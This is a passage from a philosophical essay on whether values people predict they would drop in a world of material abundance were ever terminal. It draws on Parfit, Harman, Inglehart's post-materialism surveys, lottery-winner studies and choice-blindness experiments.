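Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In a later version of the case, in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), the young man says that a later self who asked for her consent would be "corrupted".

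Parfit does not say why the ideals would fade. The inheritance is a likely cause. If so, the young man is predicting what abundance would do to him personally. He expects to lose the value while the peasants still have no land, so it would not just be dormant.

The sceptic's reasoning gives the wrong result here, because the young man's value would fade, yet few people would conclude that he holds it loosely. The question about suffering gives the wrong result too. If an interviewer asked whether he would still care about landless peasants at fifty, he would have to say that he feared not, and the interviewer would conclude that he holds the value loosely. The interviewer would also need to ask what he is doing now to prevent the change, to distinguish him from a man who shrugs and says that everyone is a socialist at twenty.

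In middle age, the Russian asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise. Parfit notes that people can usually release others from promises made to them, but not when something clouds their judgement, as when a smoker begs a friend for the cigarettes he once made her promise to withhold. The Russian's judgement is clear, but his wife might feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that this cynical landowner cannot speak for him. Parfit thinks this way of talking is often reasonable. On his view, being the same person over time consists in links such as memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When these links have weakened, people may speak of an earlier and a later self.

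Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning also undermines the young man's plan. If one self cannot bind another, he had no right to sign away an inheritance that would belong to the later self. Twenty years would also have changed his wife, so she might no longer be bound by what a younger woman promised. Beck points out that she would also be a widow if losing one's ideals counts as a death. He adds that the husband would keep some of his memories, traits and projects after losing his socialism. She made her promise to the whole young man, so the older one keeps some right to release her.

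Beck's objections seem strong against the wife's reasons for refusing. They do not show that the young man was insincere, since a person can care deeply about something and have no authority over what he will do about it later. But they affect how much his sacrifice proves. If the landowner is a different self, the young man is giving away someone else's money, which is much easier than giving up his own future fortune, as he does on the ordinary view. He may also enjoy thinking of himself as a man who gives away estates. The document is good evidence of commitment, though not quite as good as giving up something he needed at the time.

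How people feel about a predicted change can be evidence of what they value now, even when they can do nothing to stop it. Parfit quotes a passage in which Proust's narrator dreads losing the people he loves, and dreads even more that he will one day stop feeling the loss. He dreads becoming indifferent because he still cares about them. Mara, by contrast, was quite content when she pictured her evenings with the cello. That is slight evidence that her stated value was not terminal, unless she was content because she had pictured a world where nobody needed a nurse.

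### Wants that do not need to last

Some wants are conditional on the person still having them. Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the moon rises later tonight. If the wish has gone by then, there is no reason to swim. Other wants have no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions and fears. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows he will never see her again and that the feeling will not last.

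The traveller wants the woman opposite him to succeed for her own sake, since he will gain nothing by it and will never find out whether she did. So a person can want something for its own sake for a single afternoon and know in advance that they will stop. This is a problem for the sceptic's first step, that a terminal value does not depend on circumstances. The traveller cares largely because he sat opposite her, even though he wants her to succeed whether or not he goes on caring.

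A want that fades was not necessarily weak either. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying regularly into a fund for it, until a new passion makes him stop caring about the city. He asks whether he would still have a reason to pay. Whatever the answer, his fifty years of payments would make it strange to conclude that he had never cared about Venice.

Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if his desires later changed. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. He explains that far more things deserve concern than one person can be strongly concerned about, so people's attention moves between them. Mara could likewise drift from nursing to music without judging that nursing mattered less.

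One can test whether a want has this kind of condition by asking, "Do you want this even if you later stop wanting it?" Mara would probably say no about playing the cello next Thursday, but she would say yes about her patients not suffering that day.

### Values a person expects to hold later

Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel thinks the man could respond decisively in either of two ways. He could be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight. Or he could treat both sets of values as preferences, under the principle "Live in the life-style of your choice", and take care not to spoil his chances of becoming respectable.

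Ines could respond in the same two ways. She could say that the woman in abundance would be wrong about the nation, and go on as before. Or she could say that people change, and keep up some hobbies for when it happens. Her choice would be some evidence of how she holds the value now, but it would not be conclusive, because a person can be devoted to an aim and still prepare for losing it.

Parfit uses the example against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to everything they want now or will want in future. If the young man's values rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting, he cannot give equal weight to things he now thinks contemptible, and has to give priority to the values he accepts at present. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, holds that reasons people will have later sometimes carry authority in their present decisions.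 Mara could then have a reason to keep practising her scales for the sake of the musician she may become, and relieving suffering would still be just as much her aim today.

If people instead expect to grow wiser, it seems that they should defer to their later values. Parfit replies that someone who expects to be wiser, and can already predict what they will conclude, has in effect changed their mind. This seems to fit Ines, who said she would be faintly embarrassed to have cared about her nation's rank. If she thinks the embarrassment would be justified, her confidence in the value is already weak, and she can find that out without imagining a future. If she thinks that comfort would make her shallow, she has no reason to doubt the value because of her prediction.

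Parfit thinks neither assumption is generally safer. People learn from experience, but they also lose their ideals and their judgement. He remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works. He also takes seriously the worry that it is arrogant to assume one's present values are right. But that worry applies equally to preferring one's own values to those of other well-informed people, so it would give Mara's later self no more authority than a wise colleague who disagreed with her.

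### Wanting what is within reach

Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people's wants have shrunk or shifted to fit what they can get, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The sceptic may suspect that scarcity has shaped Mara's value in this way. She might have wanted to be a musician at seventeen, found that her family could not pay for lessons, and learned to admire nurses. If so, her turning to the cello once abundance made it possible would undo that earlier adjustment.

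But people can also adapt to abundance. Someone who lived for thirty years in a world without scarcity would have few chances to do anything difficult for others, and might come to think that doing so was overrated. Her new preference for quiet music would suit her circumstances as well as nursing once did. Showing that a value suited a person's circumstances is therefore a reason to examine it in both worlds, but it doesn't favour either world's values.

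It would help to know how each preference came about and whether it would last if the person's options changed. If Mara had turned down a free place at a conservatoire at thirty, her nursing would look less like sour grapes. If the woman in abundance went back to nursing as soon as somebody fell ill, her fondness for a quiet life would look shallower than her attachment to nursing. A value that began as an adjustment can also become a real attachment, as seems to have happened with Mara's aim, which began in loneliness but came to be about more than that.

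### Being glad afterwards

Suppose that Mara is right, and that in abundance she would be thoroughly glad to have left nursing. Someone could argue from her gladness there that her present aim is a mistake. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines arguments of this form. Harman was deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film, and concluded that she should work because she would be glad of it the next day. That reasoning looks sound, but a fourteen-year-old could use it to conclude that she should have a baby now, because she would love the child and be glad she had it. If she waited until her twenties, she would also love the child she had then and be glad she had waited. She could therefore use the same reasoning to conclude both that she should conceive now and that she should not.

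Harman thinks the young mother's gladness would be reasonable. She sets aside cases of unreasonable gladness, such as when a drug makes people delighted with terrible choices. The mother can see clearly that waiting would have made her life go better and still not wish that she had waited, because she loves this child. Before conceiving, she does not yet have the love that later makes her preference reasonable.

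The reasoning might seem to rest on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires and rejects. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later prefer it, that the later preference will be reasonable, and that she will then be in no worse position to know the facts or to judge what has value. Harman's objection is that what it is reasonable to prefer changes with the people someone loves and the kind of person they have become. A similar principle for beliefs is fairly plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same.

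Another of her examples is about her own character. She does not mind what others would call her laziness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. If she joined the Army Reserves, she would become tough and respectful and be pleased about it, but she does not think this gives her a reason to join. She argues similarly about the parents of a deaf baby. If they left the deafness untreated, they would come to love the adult it had shaped. She thinks they should still choose treatment, though she accepts that this is controversial.

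Harman rejects Reflection for Desires, the principle that a person should now prefer what they will later prefer. The sceptic needs a stronger principle, on which Mara's later preference shows what she already values, or shows that she never valued relieving suffering for its own sake. But if she can reasonably prefer something later without being required to prefer it now, her later preference hardly proves that she already prefers it.

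However, Harman accepts this kind of reasoning in the case of the paper, because her gladness is a sign that working would be the better choice in the ways she should care about when she chooses. Harman's counterexamples depend mainly on new attachments and changes of character, and Mara's pleasure in abundance might well depend on friends she had made there. But the gladness matters when it points to something the person already has reason to care about. Suppose Ines would be glad to have stopped caring about rank because she had noticed that it made her cruel to foreigners. She could notice that today, and it would count against the value today.

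### Whether a value that changes can have been terminal

A sceptic may say that terminal values never change, by definition, so if Mara's value would change, it was never terminal, and neither was the Russian's. The sceptic is right about some cases. If a man wants his car keys only so that he can drive to the shop for chocolate, and stops wanting them when he hears that the shop has run out, he has not lost a terminal value.

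People have disputed this reply at length on internet forums. In one discussion, a participant recalled that freedom from authority had once felt like a terminal value, and that argument had seemed unable to persuade people who disagreed. Two years later, after reading, thinking and trying to run a local group, the participant had come to admire strong leaders somewhat. The participant wrote that if freedom had been a terminal value, the term had lost much of its meaning, and that if it had not been, perhaps nobody had any terminal values. Another participant pointed out that one could always say the value had turned out not to be terminal, but then nobody could learn from the example how real terminal values behave. The first participant later explained that freedom still felt like a fundamental value, but that order had become a value as well, so the most dramatic change in the discussion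 was partly the addition of a value.

Another dispute was about people who discover that the world is not as they thought. One participant suggested perhaps defining values as whatever survives such a discovery. A child who comes home expecting a cake and finds that his mother was too busy to bake one still values cake. Similarly, a believer who loses faith would still value God if God existed. Others thought the comparison failed because the child does not think anything else is good because of the cake, whereas some believers think that everything good is good because of God. If such a believer lost faith, all of their values might change.

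The definition has serious drawbacks. If terminal values cannot change, nobody can know that they have one until they have lived through everything that might change it. It also implies that a mother who felt nothing for her son after a stroke had never loved him for his own sake, even when she sat up with him through croup. The traveller on the train could not have wanted the stranger's success for its own sake, because he would forget her by the weekend.

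Defenders can avoid some of these results by looking for a more general value that stayed fixed. If a man comes to love poetry at forty, they can say he always wanted pleasure and has found a new source of it. But they could have said the same if he had taken up jazz, so knowing that he wants pleasure doesn't help predict which he will choose. One forum participant traced a love of roller coasters and a dancing game to a wish for fun, and that to a wish to be happy. Another replied that this would make everything worth discussing instrumental and leave "happiness" as a label for a vast range of experiences. Mara's care for her patients, the Russian's socialism and Tomas's joints would all become means to one vague end.

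If the sceptic uses "terminal" to mean only "never changes", then saying that Mara's value was not terminal just repeats that it would change. It does not follow that she wanted it for the sake of something else, or that she was only weakly committed to it. The sceptic would need a separate argument for those more interesting claims.

The decision theory that separates U from P may make the definition look more natural than it is, because it gives each agent one fixed U. An agent that chooses by its present U will usually treat a change to U as damage. But the theory assumes that U is fixed, so it is not evidence that people have anything that stable.

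A milder definition would count a value as terminal only if it would survive better information and sound reasoning. Under this definition, the stroke wouldn't show that the mother's love was never terminal, because a stroke is neither information nor reasoning. But to apply the definition to Mara, one would have to decide which effects of abundance count as better reasoning and which are more like the stroke, a distinction Carlsmith found very hard to draw.

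### When a value would stay the same

A prediction of no change also does not show that a value was terminal. It is good evidence of commitment only if few loose holders make the same prediction. The illustrative figures assume this, so only 8 of the 44 people who predicted no change were loose holders. The assumption may not hold, because many people like to think of themselves as constant. If 60% of the loose holders predicted no change, as 60% of the committed ones do, the prediction would leave the chance that someone is a loose holder unchanged at 0.4.

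Dogmatism can produce the same answer. Calling a value terminal is convenient in an argument because it leaves opponents nothing to question, and someone who does it often enough may come to believe it. The forum participant who had changed their mind about authority noticed that people asked for their terminal values tend to name whatever divides them from their political opponents, and seldom mention friendship or beauty, which hardly anyone disputes. Ines might insist at dinner that she would put her nation first in any possible world, while thinking mainly of the guest she is arguing with.

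Devout people sometimes cannot imagine losing their faith, and may feel that whoever lost it would no longer be them, much as the Russian felt about his ideals. In the forum dispute, one side took this as a sign that such values run deep. The other suspected that religions encourage the feeling because it helps to keep their members. Some people who once felt that way have left their religions and later denied that anything essential had been lost, so being unable to imagine a change partly reflects the limits of a person's imagination.

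An instrumental value can also outlast almost any change if people always need what it helps them get. Ines would want her nation to be admired for as long as she thought admiration kept it safe, which could be the rest of her life if some states kept their armies in a world of plenty. Mara would still want a good night's sleep in any such world, mostly for the sake of the next day.

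## How values change when people become materially secure

Many people alive today are far more materially secure than their grandparents were, and a few have become rich overnight. Because nobody can visit the world without scarcity that Mara, Tomas and Ines imagine, these people's stated values are the closest available check on predictions about how values would change there.

### Growing up without want

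The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) that prosperity was changing the priorities of whole generations. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008), he restated the theory and compared it with 35 years of surveys.

The theory combines two hypotheses. According to the scarcity hypothesis, people give priority to their most pressing needs, which are food and safety when those are uncertain. When people feel secure, they pay more attention to belonging, esteem, self-expression and beauty. According to the socialisation hypothesis, people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in and change little in adulthood, so a society's values shift mainly as younger people replace older ones. Values respond to how secure people feel, which depends on welfare provision as well as income.

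If the socialisation hypothesis is right, adults who moved into a world of abundance would keep most of their priorities. Ines, who grew up hearing about her grandmother's life under occupation, predicts that in such a world she would be embarrassed to have cared about her nation's rank. Her granddaughter may be more likely to feel that way than she is.

To test the theory, interviewers asked people which goals on a list they considered most important. The shortest list has four: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in important government decisions, and protecting freedom of speech. Inglehart called people "materialists" if their top two were order and prices, "post-materialists" if they chose the other two, and "mixed" if they chose one of each. Longer lists add economic growth and fighting crime to the materialist goals, and more say at work and a society where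 ideas count to the post-materialist goals.

In 1970 surveys in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, while post-materialists were slightly more numerous among those under 25. These ratios leave out people with mixed priorities, who can be the largest group. In western Germany in 1996 and 1997, 55% of people were mixed, 29% were materialists and 16% were post-materialists.

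A single survey cannot show why the young are less materialist than the old. The young might have grown up in better times, or they might become materialists too once they have children and a mortgage. From 1970 to 2006, Inglehart therefore tracked groups of people born in the same years. Every group became more materialist in bad economic times, especially when inflation was high, but moved back afterwards. Over the whole period, no group became more materialist as it aged, and most became slightly more post-materialist.

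Meanwhile, the older groups were dying out. Across the six countries, materialists outnumbered post-materialists four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly ahead. In the United States, materialists went from outnumbering post-materialists three to one to being outnumbered two to one. In Europe, the percentage of post-materialists minus the percentage of materialists had risen by 19 points by 1992. Inglehart and his colleague Paul Abramson estimated that it would have risen by only two points if nobody had died or come of age.

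The shift then slowed. Europeans born after 1965 were no more post-materialist than those born in the two decades before them. Inglehart argues that this was because security had stopped rising. Economies were still growing, but widening inequality meant that most people's real incomes hardly grew, while governments cut welfare and many young people could not find work. His data end in 2006, so they do not show how later shocks, such as the financial crisis and the inflation of the early 2020s, affected these generations.

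### Inflation, education and adult change

One of the four goals is fighting rising prices, so people's answers could reflect this year's prices instead of their lasting values. Two other political scientists, Clarke and Dutt, developed this objection in 1991, pointing out that the list does not mention unemployment. When inflation falls and jobs disappear, a worried worker has less reason to choose prices and may pick "more say in government" instead. He then looks less materialist, although he is just as anxious about money. In later surveys in Canada and Germany, Clarke and his colleagues replaced the item about prices with one about creating jobs. In Canada, this reduced the number of post-materialists.

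Inglehart and Abramson agreed that inflation affects the answers, but argued that it could not explain the long-term trend. After allowing for both inflation and unemployment, they still found a shift towards post-materialism in Western Europe. They also cited Clarke's own German data. In April 1997, unemployment was 19% in eastern Germany and 8.4% in the west. If unemployment caused people to be wrongly classified as post-materialists, the east should have had a larger share of them, but it had 9%, compared with 16% in the west. This comparison is not decisive, because East Germans also had a very different history, but it makes it unlikely that unemployment explains most of the trend. However, it doesn't show that the four goals measure people's values well, and the Canadian result shows that people's scores depend on what else is on the list.

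Raymond Duch and Michael Taylor challenged the socialisation hypothesis in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition* (1993). They found that economic security in people's youth had no significant effect on their later answers. Current economic conditions did have an effect, and education explained why younger people scored higher. Abramson and Inglehart objected that the analysis left out everyone born before the Second World War, who had known the worst hardship. Duch and Taylor reported that including them made little difference. Abramson and Inglehart also argued that education is largely a sign of a secure childhood. Educated people were more post-materialist even among Germans and Italians who went to school under Hitler and Mussolini, when schools did little to encourage support for free speech.

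That is a good reason to doubt that lessons in democracy explain the whole effect of education. But long schooling could still make people more confident in their own opinions, whatever their teachers wanted. The surveys cannot easily separate this effect from that of having parents who could afford to keep them in school.

There is also evidence that adults' values change more than Inglehart's theory suggests. In *El cambio de valores intracohorte en Europa occidental*, Tormos uses surveys that cover a longer period and finds that people born in the same years moved steadily towards post-materialism as Europe grew richer. If so, Ines's own values might change as well as her granddaughter's.

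Individual answers are also unstable. The Dutch researcher Jan van Deth interviewed the same 569 people in 1974 and 1979, and most of those who had started as materialists or post-materialists had mixed priorities by 1979. After a third round of interviews in 1985, he could better estimate people's underlying priorities, which turned out to be remarkably stable. So a single answer is unreliable even when the question is directly about present priorities. Mara's description of her life in abundance may be unreliable for the same reason, since she gave it only once, at the end of a hard week.

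### What people rank first and what they value

Inglehart's respondents had to rank their goals, and a ranking can change even when the underlying values don't. Suppose a shopkeeper in Cologne gives having enough to eat a weight of 0.7 and free speech a weight of 0.3. In 1946, a little more effort would bring him either 10 units of food or 2 of free speech. Multiplied by their weights, food scores 7 and free speech 0.6. By 1970 he has plenty to eat, and the same effort would bring only 0.5 units of food but still 2 of free speech. Food now scores 0.35, so free speech comes first although his weights haven't changed. Inglehart compares the scarcity hypothesis to diminishing marginal utility, the principle that the more of something a person has, the less an extra unit is worth to them. He also says that virtually everyone wants freedom and autonomy, including people who are too hungry to put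 them first.

Bean and Papadakis tested how much the ranking mattered, using Australian surveys from the 1980s. When people ranked the goals, their answers formed the pattern Inglehart had found. When people rated each goal separately, those who cared more about materialist goals tended to care more about post-materialist ones too, and post-materialism was no longer related to age. Inglehart replied that ratings let people hurry down a list approving of everything, whereas ranking makes them decide what matters most. He also said the result was unsurprising because most people value both kinds of goal.

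His reply reasonably defends ranking as a way to measure priorities. But it also means that someone who moves from one category to the other usually still values everything they did before. The sceptic needs evidence that people stop caring about things they once valued, and a change in priorities does not provide it.

The goals themselves make the sceptic's case even harder to defend. Hardly anyone wants stable prices for their own sake. People want their wages to keep buying food, and they stop thinking about prices when prices stop rising. Free speech could be either a means or an end. One person may want it because it exposes corrupt ministers, and another because being silenced is an insult even when it has no other consequences. The interviewers did not ask for reasons, so they would have put both people in the same category.

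Also, much of the shift took place between generations rather than within individuals. The shopkeeper's granddaughter may never have shared his priorities, so she had nothing to give up. He could have gone on caring firmly about food and order until he died. The next generation's different priorities are therefore poor evidence that he held his own values loosely.

### Security and power

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of values comes closer to what people want from life. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines a value as a desirable goal that guides someone's life across different situations, and he distinguishes ten, including security, power, achievement, self-direction (independent thought and action), benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). In samples from 67 nations, he found the same pattern of which values support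 each other and which conflict, although people differed a great deal in which values they considered important.

Schwartz says that people usually adapt to their circumstances by giving more importance to values they can easily attain and less to those they are prevented from pursuing. For example, people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more and conformity less. Security and power are exceptions because they matter more to people who lack them and less to people who attain them easily. Schwartz thinks Abraham Maslow's distinction between deficit needs and growth needs may explain this. A deficit need, such as hunger, weakens once people meet it, while a growth need, such as curiosity, can get stronger as people satisfy it.

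Abundance would free Tomas to choose his own projects, so self-direction would probably become more important to him. Ines's wish for national standing combines two things that Schwartz separates. She wants her country to be safe, and that concern should weaken if the country became permanently safe. But she may also enjoy its prestige, which Schwartz counts as a form of power. Prestige would still be hard to attain, because countries would compete for it, so there is less reason to expect her wish for it to weaken.

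It is less clear what Schwartz's rule implies for Mara. He has in mind obstacles such as disapproving friends or the demands of small children. In abundance, Mara would have fewer chances to relieve suffering, but nobody would stop her from doing it. A nurse with no patients might downgrade her concern for suffering in the same way, or the concern might merely become dormant.

The exception for security and power also weakens the sceptic's inference. If security matters less when people have it and more when they lose it, a rich man's low rating of it doesn't show that he never really valued it. He would probably rate it much higher if he lost his money. Schwartz's measure records how important a value is to someone at the time, so it can show a real drop in importance but not whether the person wanted the thing for its own sake.

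It is also hard to tell whether circumstances cause these differences. Schwartz supports his claim about security partly by comparing people in hardship with people in comfort. But as he points out, people's values also influence their circumstances. Someone who already prizes independence is more likely to look for a job that offers it.

Following the same people for decades would remove some of this uncertainty, but the effects of wealth would be hard to separate from those of age. Schwartz expects security, tradition and conformity to become more important as people lose strength and have established families and careers to protect. If a woman becomes richer between the ages of thirty and seventy but rates security the same at both ages, wealth might have made it less important to her while age made it more important.

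### Sudden money

Lotteries avoid much of this difficulty because chance decides who gets the money. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) interviewed American winners, and Powdthavee and Oswald (2014) followed British winners from year to year in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*. Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2023) used Swedish lottery data in *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences*. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which non-profit organisations gave cash to randomly chosen Americans on low incomes.

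| Study | People | Money | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doherty and colleagues | 342 winners in an eastern US state | $48,000 to $15.1 million, in instalments over twenty years | Views on estate taxes, redistribution and inequality |
| Powdthavee and Oswald | 422 people with 541 wins of £500 or more | Up to about £185,000, but usually far less | Strength of support for Labour or the Conservatives |
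| Brännlund and colleagues | 3,362 lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the draw | $277 million in total | Views on taxes and politics, beliefs about success, moral values |
| Broockman and colleagues | 1,000 recipients and 2,000 others for comparison | $1,000 a month for three years, against $50 a month | Political preferences, participation and trust |

The clearest effect in the American lottery study was that people who had won more were more hostile to estate taxes, which are charged on what people leave to their heirs. They were also slightly more hostile to redistribution, but their broader views about inequality and the role of government hardly differed. The blog post *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Ideology?* quotes the researchers as saying that the results for three of their four general questions about inequality were in the unexpected direction.

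Powdthavee and Oswald found a wider change. Each year, the people in their survey said which party they felt closest to and how strongly. Among those who had not supported the Conservatives the year before, nearly 18% of people who had won more than £500 switched to the party, compared with 13% of those who had won nothing. On a seven-point scale from strong Labour to strong Conservative support, a win of more than £500 moved people about 0.13 points to the right. The effect was mainly among men. Powdthavee and Oswald conclude that people vote partly out of self-interest.

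However, the effect seems too large for the amounts involved. Brännlund and colleagues estimate that these larger wins averaged only about £2,700. If a win of that size had this effect, $100,000 would move people by 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ). In Sweden, the corresponding estimate for people's position between left and right was 0.022 standard deviations, almost seventy times smaller and not clearly different from zero. The British estimate also has a wide margin of error, so the Swedish one is the better guide.

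In the Swedish study, the researchers compared people who had had the same chance of winning each prize. The survey invitation did not mention lotteries, so few respondents would have been trying to act like lottery winners. Each $100,000 won increased opposition to taxes on capital by 0.044 standard deviations. The effect was larger among recent winners and seemed to fade at about the rate that people spend their prizes. Because the researchers surveyed people only once, they cannot rule out that recent and earlier winners differed in some other way. But one would expect this pattern if people oppose such taxes only while they have the wealth.

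A winner who turns against the wealth tax need not have acquired a new terminal value. She may always have wanted to keep her savings and help her children, but used to have too little for the tax to affect her. If so, her change of opinion resembles the brother's change of mind about penicillin, because a different policy now serves the same ends.

The Swedish survey also included seven questions about whether particular kinds of behaviour are morally defensible, to test whether winners became more lenient about things they could now afford. The estimated effect was only 0.005 standard deviations per $100,000, with a margin of error of about 0.03. This is good evidence that moderate wealth does not quickly loosen people's morals, but weaker evidence about great wealth. If effects grow in proportion to the prize, $1 million could have shifted winners' moral views by up to a third of a standard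 deviation without the study detecting it. Nobody asked the winners what they valued for its own sake, so a winner might have answered all seven questions as before while losing interest in an ideal she had once lived by.

The results also provide a limited test of Inglehart's claim about childhood. Brännlund and colleagues examined people whose parents had won when their children were under eighteen. As adults, these people were no more likely than others to vote or stand for office. People can participate in politics in other ways, or value self-expression without voting, so this hardly refutes the socialisation hypothesis. But it suggests that having richer parents is not enough to produce the more active citizens Inglehart associated with post-materialism.

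The cash trial tested regular income instead of a single prize. It paid participants $12,000 a year, a significant rise for people on low incomes. Broockman and colleagues found no effect on political participation, and political preferences largely stayed the same. Richer people tend to be more conservative about economic policy in ordinary surveys, and the trial's results could rule out an income effect as large as that difference.

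*Key Findings*, a summary by OpenResearch, the non-profit that ran the research, reports a few small changes. Recipients felt warmer towards their state's governor. They also felt about 2 points warmer, on a scale from 0 to 100, towards both their own and other racial groups. OpenResearch suggests that the money may simply have put people in a better mood. In interviews, almost all recipients said it had not changed their political involvement. One recipient started going to political events, but she did so because of a friend she had met while volunteering at a health clinic.

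### From private wealth to general abundance

These results suggest that adults can become much richer without changing their political outlook very much. They do not show that abundance would leave the same adults unchanged, because a windfall does not remove most of the scarcity around them.

Lottery winners become richer than their neighbours, but in general abundance the neighbours would be just as comfortable. Much of the change in winners' views depends on this difference. An estate tax matters to people who have a fortune to leave in a country where other people's children will inherit nothing. If everyone's children had all they needed, parents would have little reason to argue about the tax. The most reliable finding from the lottery studies is therefore weak evidence about life in abundance.

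Money can also run out. In Sweden, only about a fifth of a typical prize still showed up in winners' registered wealth after ten years, though some of the rest had gone into cars and home improvements. Payments in the cash trial lasted three years, and someone who will be back on a low income in year four has good reason to keep thinking like a person with a low income. Inglehart's generations are a better model of abundance because their security lasted longer and whole countries shared it. But they still had to earn a living, and their progress towards post-materialism stopped when most people's security stopped improving.

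How well private wealth can substitute for abundance also depends on the value in question. It would work fairly well for Tomas. With a large enough prize, he wouldn't have to worry about rent or flatter clients, and he could find out within a few years whether he still got up early to cut joints. The only thing missing would be the experience of living among people who didn't need furniture.

A prize would change very little that matters to Ines, because it would not make her country safer. She could leave the foreign ministry and still read about border disputes every morning. Inglehart's surveys are somewhat more relevant to her because they include people who grew up without expecting invasion or hunger, though even these people lived in countries that competed for oil.

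If Mara won ten million dollars, her patients would be just as ill as before. If she stayed on the ward, that would be strong evidence that she was committed to them, because she would be giving up a life of leisure she could afford. If she left, she would be leaving people who still needed her, whereas her prediction was about a world with hardly any patients.

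## How firmly professed values are held and how well people foresee changing them

Few people win enough money to show whether they would keep doing their work if they didn't need the income, so psychologists have used easier tests of commitment. Some have tried to change people's stated values on the spot. Others have asked people to predict how they would change, then compared the predictions with what happened.

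### Values that people call absolute

Psychologists call a value "protected" if the person says they would never trade it away, whatever the benefit. In 2000, Baron and Leshner asked people whether various trade-offs would be acceptable. When someone said a thing should never be allowed, they asked that person to imagine a case in which it would be acceptable. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, a thesis that describes this work, reports that people then expressed fewer protected values. Baron and Leshner called such values "strong opinions, weakly held". The thesis suggests that people sometimes overstate ordinary moral rules, perhaps because they haven't thought of cases where breaking the rule would be right.

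Suppose Ines says she would never accept a treaty that humiliated her country. Asked for an exception, she admits after a minute's thought that she would sign one if it ended a famine in a neighboring country. She held only weakly the claim that nothing could outweigh her country's standing, but she may hold the value itself as firmly as before. She could still, for example, turn down a better-paid job to serve her country.

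People who try the abundance thought experiment are also looking for an exception to their values. When Ines imagines a world where nobody competes for oil, she is looking for a case in which her country's rank doesn't matter. Baron and Leshner's result suggests that many people would find such a case if prompted, including people who would make large sacrifices for the value today.

### Arguing for the other side

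Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test moral opinions. They approached people walking through a park, and 160 agreed to fill in a questionnaire on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements of general principle, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

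Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered versions of the same statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance now had a 9 beside a statement in favour of it. The researchers then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read out three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed, and explain them.

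People noticed slightly fewer than half of the reversals, and when they did, they usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal. Three judges who did not know the original answers rated transcripts of what people had said. For 53% of the participants, all three agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

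Some of the missed reversals involved strong opinions. The average missed reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points. People noticed reversals more often when they had answered strongly, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated this kind of result, called choice blindness, in various domains. People sometimes even like an option more a few seconds after someone secretly substitutes it for the one they chose.

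Hall and colleagues suggest that the experiment may reveal a flexibility that other methods do not detect. They also consider the possibility that people who miss a reversal never had a real opinion, but find it unattractive because it would mean that about half of Swedes had no articulated views on the most visible moral issues of the day.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that people usually have good reason to trust their own written answers. A woman who sees a 9 marked as her rating for surveillance may assume she had reasons for it and try to reconstruct them. But if she can do that fluently for an answer she never gave, the reasons people offer for their real answers are less informative than they seem. Mara can readily explain why she would spend her time on music in a world of abundance. If someone secretly changed her answer to sitting with lonely neighbours, she might explain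 that just as convincingly.

The experiment is weaker evidence about commitment, because changing sides had no consequences for participants, and probably few of them had built their lives around an issue like e-mail surveillance. Mara could miss a reversed statement about suffering and still be at work on the ward the next morning. One result suggests that involvement may matter, since politically active people were more likely to notice a reversal on the spot if they had rated current issues rather than abstract principles. However, this compares two groups of active people, so it is only indirect evidence that acting on a value makes someone's stated opinion steadier.

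People's estimates of how strong their moral opinions were did not predict whether they would notice. The question was about their moral opinions in general, so conviction about a particular issue might be a better predictor. Still, an interviewer should not rely only on asking Ines how firmly she holds her value.

### Order, wording and time to think

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities. They gave everyone the same cases in different orders. In the best-known pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one case, someone can save them by flipping a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can save them only by pushing a person into its path. People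 were more likely to judge the two acts morally equivalent if they read about the push first.

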